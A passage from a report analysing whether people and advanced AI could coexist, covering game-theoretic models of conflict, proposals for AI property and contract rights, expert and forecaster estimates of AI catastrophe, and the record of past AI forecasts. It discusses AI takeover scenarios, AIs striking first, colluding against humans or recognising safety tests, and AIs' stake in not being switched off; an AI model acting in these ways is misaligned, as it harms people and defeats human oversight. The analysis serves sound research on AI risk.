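Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

A treaty between people and AIs not to attack each other wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish that side. But courts could enforce small contracts if AIs could own money and sue. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, for example. In a hypothetical case where each trade is worth 3 units to each side and trading can continue as long as nobody attacks, 1,667 trades would give each side 5,001 units, more than it could have won by attacking.

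Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations do. They would not give AIs full privacy or let them copy or improve themselves without oversight. They think a simple right not to be switched off would do little good, because people would gain by violating it and the AIs would know this.

There is some evidence that trade prevents violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in both studies had similar abilities, and neither side expected to do without the other's work. Britain and Germany also traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

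Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting (valuing later gains less) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That holds only if the discount is small. If each trade had a one in a thousand chance of being the last, perhaps because the company might replace the AI, the expected total from trading would be only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, however long the two sides hoped to continue. Each side would then once again gain more by attacking a peaceful partner.

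Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from fighting, each has to trust the other. If an AI expects an attack, its best response is to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and hope that granting AIs rights would signal people's peaceful intentions. They admit that rights would achieve nothing with an AI strong enough to win with almost no losses.

As machines become stronger, peace may last while people's share of resources shrinks. Salib and Goldstein describe a war between people and an AI in which each side has a 50% chance of winning and the fighting would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 2%, the AI could expect about 93% from fighting and people about 5%. Both sides would still prefer peace,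 but the AI would accept it only if people kept less than about 7% of the resources, which would be hard to distinguish from machine dominance.

Owning property could also help a moderately capable AI become capable enough that it no longer needs to trade. To address this risk, Salib and Goldstein suggest pairing the AI's rights with legal duties, such as reporting how it uses computing power and not buying weapons or political influence. Property gives an AI something to lose if it breaks the law, because it can be fined. This argument holds only if people can detect violations and collect the fines, which requires some human oversight to survive.

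Guive Assadi suggests in *The case for AI property rights*, and at more length in a 2026 interview, AXRP's *48*, that machines would respect human property for their own protection. If AIs robbed people, each would have reason to fear being robbed next. The fear is plausible for an AI that expects newer models to overtake it. But societies have often taken land from one group while carefully protecting property within another, as European settlers in North America did for centuries. If machines could easily agree to deny property rights only to humans, robbing people would do little to endanger the machines' own property.

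*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could grant an AI legal rights and still lawfully switch it off if they followed a fair procedure, because the law already balances one party's rights against another's. AIs might be more willing to cooperate if they were promised a fair hearing than if they could be deleted at any time. If the switch worked, though, the arrangement would be closer to human supervision than to coexistence, and the AI would have to trust human judges with its survival.

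Broader rights would require people to give up much more. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) points out that giving someone rights means being prepared to make sacrifices for them. If people thought there was a 15% chance that a kind of robot was a person, and weighted its life accordingly, they would have to save 34 such robots instead of five humans, even though the robots were probably not conscious. Votes weighted at 15% would cause a similar problem once AIs outnumbered people. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose avoid much of this problem because they depend on how an AI behaves, whether or not it is conscious, and don't have to include a vote.

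### Machines that care

Shared values could protect people even if machines could repair themselves and had nothing to buy from humans. A machine that valued people's lives and freedom would have a reason to keep the peace, because taking everything from them would defeat its purpose. Similarly, most people refrain from harming their elderly parents because they care about them, not because they expect payment.

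Coexistence wouldn't require people and machines to agree about everything. People with very different religions live in the same street because they accept a few rules about violence, property and promises. Coexistence on similar terms would need much less agreement than harmonising the world's ethical systems. *Safety without alignment* (2023) argues that such harmonisation would take decades or even centuries, which is too slow if AGI is near.

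*Safety without alignment* proposes relying on an AI's own capacity for logical reasoning instead of imposed human values. This is attractive because reasoning gets stronger as an AI develops, whereas a restraint that people designed for a weak system may fail on a strong one. But good reasoning doesn't determine an AI's goals. An AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers could reason perfectly and still conclude that it should take over the power stations. Peace is logical when the other side can fight back or has something to offer, so this proposal may fail when people can neither fight back nor offer anything, which is when they most need protection.

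Shared values would also have to survive competition. Caring about people takes resources, so in Lo and Zhao's model a lineage that cares would fall behind one that doesn't unless something rewarded caring. Hendrycks worries about the same selection pressure. Unlike the lineages in the model, real machines could anticipate this pressure. If most of them cared about people, they could refuse to build or supply less caring competitors, much as a profession expels members who break its rules.

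It would be hard to tell machines that cared about people from machines that were only waiting for an opportunity to act against them. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* describes testing AI systems in artificial environments that they mistake for the real world, but a capable system might recognise the test.

A single machine that could destroy humanity at will would still be dominant even if it cared about people, and their safety would depend on its values never changing. Coexistence would need several machines, or machines and people together, strong enough to stop any one machine whose values changed.

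Suppose there are five equally powerful AI systems, and any three could seize control by acting together. Each has a 10% chance of having values that would lead it to join such an attempt. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least three would join is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single dominant system. If all five learned their values from the same flawed training method, the probability could be close to 10%.

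## What odds do experts and forecasters give?

The probabilities in those examples are invented, because nobody can work out a failure rate for superintelligence from past cases. The closest thing to real odds is the guesses of informed people. Researchers have asked AI scientists, economists, professional forecasters and safety specialists, and the groups' median estimates of the chance of an AI disaster range from under 1% to 25%. Some of that gap reflects disagreement, and the rest arises because the questions used different disasters, deadlines and assumptions.

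### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run the longest series of expert surveys. It surveys people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences, whether or not they work on safety. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the project's fourth survey, from December 2024.

Its most quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. In the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison. The median doubled, while the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest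 shift in opinion can make the median jump from 5% to 10%.

AI Impacts put three versions of the question to different groups. Across all three versions, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Many of these people are probably not pessimists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 68% of researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

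HLMI is AI Impacts' term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which researchers give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving has moved closer in every survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The predicted wait shrank by 27 years, but eight of those are just the time that passed between the first and last surveys. Most of the remaining change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

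The same surveys also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the 2024 answer was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for HLMI. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. There was also a gap in 2023, when the date for all occupations was 2116, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, conceded that the headline HLMI date is biased because it leaves out the answers about occupations, so it is better to quote both 2042 and 2098 when reporting the researchers' forecast.

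### Who replied?

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results will exaggerate the field's concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility of an alarmist bias in the 2023 survey.

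Grace answers the concern that people worried about AI were more likely to respond in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants, and about 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. About 15% of those invited replied, which is typical for a survey of this size. Only one respondent in ten reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given those effects little or no thought had a median estimate of 5%, the same as the full group.

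That last result is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the median. It also weakens the case for treating the figure as expert opinion, because people who had barely thought about the question gave the same answer as people who had studied it. Technical research, on image recognition for example, doesn't teach people how governments respond to a failing AI system.

Grace's defence also rests on the 2023 survey, and a smaller share replied in 2024. The possible bias is easy to illustrate. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others. They made up 51% of respondents, so their share of everyone invited would be:

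(51 ÷ 2) ÷ (51 ÷ 2 + 49) ≈ 34%

A third of the field would still be a lot of people, though the median would drop below 10%. The sample may also be skewed in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

A researcher can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern, but its response rate was 4%.

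### LEAP's panel

When separate surveys give different results, it is hard to know whether people changed their minds or different people replied. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to avoid this problem by surveying the same people for three years, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that collect numerical forecasts and the reasons for them. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry experts, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Sarma and colleagues think repeated questioning may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

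In LEAP surveys in summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. The average expected score rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Experts now give level 10 an 11% chance.

The spring 2026 survey also asked about AGI, and the dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters come from it. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups give 80%. To qualify, an AI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert, again assuming AGI comes, gives a 25%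 chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Dropping the assumption makes AGI noticeably later:

By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures, the chance of AGI does not pass 50% until the late 2050s. AI Impacts' respondents expected HLMI by 2042, although it is harder to achieve because machines must be able to do every task more cheaply than people. The two surveys used different samples and worded their questions differently. LEAP asked for the chance that more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists, which depends on the panel's standards as well as on AI. The institute had to revise its account of an earlier survey after readers objected to how it had interpreted a question of this type.

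From 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

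| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional forecasts, so the 10% isn't the panel's overall estimate. Someone who considered only these two scenarios, and thought them equally likely, would put the chance by 2100 at 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports that, with rapid progress, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

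The panel considers smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Supposing such an event happens, both groups put a one-in-four chance on its coming by 2031. Another group of experts seems much more alarmed about the next few years. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, a procedure known as a Delphi study. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

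1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap a good deal, so the true combined figure would be lower. But LEAP's one-in-four chance by 2031 is conditional on an event happening at all, so the panel's overall chance for that date must be below 25%. People may give higher numbers when asked about separate dangers than when asked a single question about all of them.

### A tournament and a summit

Before LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists estimated risks, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored soon enough to be useful, so for the distant questions the institute rewarded participants partly for predicting each other's answers. It defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

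| Median estimate for 2100, made in 2022 | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Individual estimates varied enormously around the medians. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of extinction estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* found that the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on questions that have since been resolved, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

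The experts thought catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. LEAP's 10% is the chance of catastrophe, not extinction. If LEAP's experts also thought catastrophe was four times as likely, they would put the chance of extinction in the rapid world at around 2.5%.

AI safety specialists give the highest median estimate. In February 2026, people due to attend a Summit on Existential Security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more. Their median estimate for when AI would be able to automate over 90% of 2025's jobs was 2033.

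These people have thought harder about the subject than most of AI Impacts' respondents. But they chose their careers and were invited largely because they take the danger seriously, and one critic objected that the summit favoured one cluster of views even within AI safety. Audiences can be self-selected in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that at a Harvard event on AI risk, the average answer to a slightly altered AI Impacts question was about 50% before anyone had spoken.

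An estimate can also match the published polls without supporting them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median matches the human researchers' latest figure, but the models learned from text that discusses such estimates, so they are probably repeating them.

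### Named individuals

A few people's estimates made world news in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view, not the company's, and that he considered the risk from present models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times.

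Others gave higher estimates, two of which appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown, which would mean roughly a one-in-three chance each year. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

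Some specialists reject giving odds at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. This objection applies to any probability for an event that has never happened, but applies less to LEAP, whose shorter-term questions will have answers by the early 2030s. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one particular route to extinction. He thinks an AI's attempt to make a deadly virus would more likely fail than work, because the steps have to happen in exactly the right order and conditions.

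A few experts' estimates can't show what the whole field thinks. Hubinger's estimate made headlines around the world because it was frightening and came from inside a leading company, and the press would have ignored a colleague who put the risk at 0.1%.

### What is in the other 90%?

A 10% chance of disaster leaves a 90% chance for all the futures without that disaster, and coexistence is only one of them. People may also go on supervising the machines, machines may rule but treat people well, advanced AI may never arrive, or humanity may suffer some other catastrophe first.

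If a forecaster gives 10% to extinction or severe disempowerment by 2100 and, like LEAP's median expert, 20% to a century without AGI, 70% is left for supervision, coexistence and benign machine dominance. The two answers don't show how to divide that 70%, so the chance of coexistence could be anywhere from 0 to 70%. The chance of machine dominance could be as high as 80%, if all of the 70% went to benign dominance and the extinction or disempowerment also left machines in charge.

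Researchers' odds of good and bad outcomes don't show whether they expect coexistence, human supervision or machine dominance. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers to spread their probability over five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers as 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad (for example, human extinction). None of the five options specifies who is in control. Two people who both expect a wise machine government could therefore rate it "extremely good" and "extremely bad" if they disagree about whether self-government matters more than comfort.

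The word "disempowerment" is ambiguous in the same way. One of the summit's attendees didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like those alive today remained. Another excluded cases in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of their values, although AI would then be making the decisions. Both would call Moravec's "children of our minds" a success, but in this report they count as machine dominance. The 25% median may therefore leave out some futures in which people can't overrule machines.

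An estimate of extinction risk leaves out even more, because it excludes takeovers that some people survive. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI takes over and kills everyone, and thinks a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, that forecaster's chance of a takeover is 20%.

One of AI Impacts' three versions asks specifically how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. In 2023 its median was 10%, twice that of the version about AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way those advances could cause such a disaster. Different people answered the two versions, and mentioning a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, as it did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Even this version leaves out a loss of control that does people no serious harm.

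In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults whether AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought this somewhat or very likely, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. So at least a tenth of those polled thought it likely that people would lose control, but not that they would be destroyed, a case that expert surveys tend to miss. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and someone who answers "somewhat likely" may mean 30% or 70%.

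A poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 can be misread in the same way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% expect an extremely negative long-run impact and 48.5% expect a good one. The 9.7% is the share of researchers who think the worst outcome is the most likely, not a probability of that outcome like AI Impacts' 10%. Many of the other researchers may still give it a 10% chance.

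None of these expert surveys asks for the probability of coexistence. Hinton has said that nobody knows whether people can coexist with superintelligence.

### Ten per cent by when?

Hubinger's 10% refers to the next ten years, LEAP's to the period until 2100, and AI Impacts' main question sets no deadline at all. To compare the first two, it helps to convert them into a yearly risk. If the danger in each year is constant, the chance of getting through a period without the disaster is:

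survival = exp(−hazard × years)

Here "exp" is the exponential function, and the hazard is the yearly rate at which the disaster strikes if it hasn't happened yet. A 10% chance of disaster means a 90% chance of survival, which requires a hazard of about 1.1% a year over ten years, or about 0.14% a year over the 74 years to 2100. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies a yearly hazard more than seven times that of LEAP's 10%. The difference is even larger than this suggests, because he meant everyone and LEAP meant a tenth of humanity.

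Journalists can change a forecast's deadline without noticing. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's period correctly in its text but uses "this decade" in its summary. If that means by the end of 2030, the implied hazard rises to about 2.4% a year.

LEAP's three dates allow a finer calculation. With rapid progress, the medians were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so survival falls from 100% to 99%, then to 95% and 90%. The first period, from the survey to the end of 2030, is about four and a half years:

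To 2030: ln(1 ÷ 0.99) ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.2% a year

2030 to 2050: ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.2% a year

2050 to 2100: ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90) ÷ 50 ≈ 0.1% a year

The yearly risk stays level until the middle of the century and then halves to 0.1%. This would make sense if people had learned to manage very capable AI after living with it for 25 years, or if the worst systems had already done their damage. But if the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the total would reach 50% around 2640, so a low figure for 2100 doesn't mean the long-run risk is low.

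The halving deserves only limited weight, because the medians for different dates may come from different people. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 6% by 2100, a second at 1% and 10%, and a third at 20% and 40%. The medians are 5% and 10%, as in LEAP, which imply a risk of about 5% between 2050 and 2100 if no catastrophe happens before then. But the forecasters' own answers imply risks of about 1%, 9% and 25%, so none of them believes the 5% figure. The medians from AI Impacts' 2016 question have the same problem. One person's probabilities for the five outcomes should add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 80%.

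With that warning, average yearly rates make the main estimates easier to compare.

| Who | Event | Chance | Period | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% | To 2100 | 0.005% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 3% | To 2100 | 0.04% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2% | To 2100 | 0.03% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 10% | To 2100 | 0.14% |
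| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% | To 2100 | 0.4% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% | Ten years | Over 1% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | None given | Unknown |

The question in the last row has no deadline, so the answer could mean almost any yearly risk. AI Impacts' third version of the question sets a deadline of 100 years, and its median in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the version without a deadline. Perhaps researchers think that a disaster will come within a century or not at all. It seems at least as likely that many chose a number to mean "small, but worth worrying about", and would have given the same one for 50 years or 500.

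## How accurate have past forecasts of AI and robots been?

Forecasters have made many predictions about AI and robots that we can already check, unlike forecasts for 2100. Their record shows whether they tend to expect change too soon or too late, and how far to trust their probabilities.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance isn't wrong just because it happens. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, can only be judged over many forecasts. Even over 100 forecasts, luck can make a large difference. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 70% chance, anywhere from about 61 to 79 of them could easily happen.

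A well-calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. Suppose it rains on half the days in some city. One forecaster says 50% every morning. Another says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The first rain forecaster averages 0.25, and the second averages 0.09.

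The score also encourages honesty, which is one reason LEAP uses it, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance, and says so, can expect a score of:

0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

If they exaggerated and said 0%, their expected score would be 0.20. Any other dishonest answer would also have a worse expected score than the honest one. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score 0.64 on one in five of their 20% forecasts, so a single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting.

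### A million-dollar problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved one. LEAP then asked its panel how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve it. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

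It took about a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI system's solution on 8 September 2026. The median expert's scores for the two later dates are therefore:

By 2030: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

By 2040: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, for a score of 0.25 or better, and another quarter gave 10% or less, for a score of 0.81 or worse. The superforecasters' median was almost the same as the experts'. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* has a median forecast of 40% from 225 people, which would score 0.36.

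These scores are provisional because LEAP's question also requires the institute to report that AI found the solution or helped substantially. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and it took seven years to recognise the earlier solution. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. If the institute has made no such report by the end of 2030, LEAP will record the answer as no, and the median expert's forecast of 20% will score 0.04 instead of 0.64.

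Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, read these rules before answering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, but only 2% for 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He may get an excellent score for 2027 even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Other panellists also mentioned the two-year rule, so some of their low numbers reflected that rule, and they may have thought AI was better at mathematics than their answers suggest.

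Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities tended to ignore or dismiss such statements. One expert instead cited the institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. A rival company produced the solution 20 months after Hassabis spoke.

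Many of the doubters also pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years. Such a record is usually a sensible starting point for a forecast. It failed here because it covered the work of human mathematicians, and AI systems had now begun doing mathematics too.

### Other tests of software forecasts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 with known answers. Four of those 38 concern AI. Three are about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and the fourth is about winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

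| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' olympiad forecasts scored 0.95 and the specialists' scored 0.84, both close to the worst possible score. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the specialists gave them 24.6%.

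The superforecasters were still as accurate as the specialists across all 38 questions. Their caution made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

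Individual forecasters of both kinds did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than predicting that the trend would continue.

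LEAP's panel seems to have been too cautious again this spring. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the longest software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, with more than seven months of the year left.

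People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, much earlier than most experts do.

| Result for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
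| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The respondents also misjudged AI's effects on the world. Although they were enthusiastic about AI, they forecast only about half the actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. They overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

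### Promises of thinking machines

Forecasters used to overestimate AI and have begun to underestimate it only fairly recently. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Such predictions gave AI a reputation for always being a few decades away. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, note that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made.

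Most researchers may never have believed the boldest promises. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, published in 1973, about when computers would match adult human intelligence. Only 18% chose 20 years or less, and the largest group chose more than 50 years. The scientists also rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

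By 2006 many researchers had become very pessimistic about progress. At a conference marking 50 years of AI, 41% of respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. The question hasn't been settled, but those answers seem much less likely to be right now than they did then.

In their own survey, from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. No such machines existed by 2022, so the 10% forecast gets a good score, 0.01, though a 1% forecast would have scored even better. The result is almost no help in judging whether a 50% chance by 2040 is reasonable.

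Warwick's predictions are hard to score. In 1995 he predicted a computer that could match some human thinking, and this has clearly arrived, nearly 20 years before his deadline. He also thought the takeover could begin by the end of the century, but that deadline hasn't passed yet, and his later prediction of "before long" gives no date.

Moravec was more precise. He predicted reptile-level universal robots by 2010, but the robots people bought were vacuum cleaners. General-purpose robots are still mostly being tested in 2026, so he was at least 16 years too early. But his prediction that machines would reason like people in the 2030s may well prove right for software. He assumed that robots would acquire useful bodies before good minds, but so far the software has advanced faster.

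### Cars without drivers

Self-driving cars have been the most public disappointment in robotics. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 predictions about them that Brooks had collected from leading executives in 2017. None of the 18 due by the end of 2025 came true on time.

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. For example, he expected driverless taxis to reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo, the American leader, was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. To prove him wrong, it would then have to grow fivefold, to 50, in 2027.

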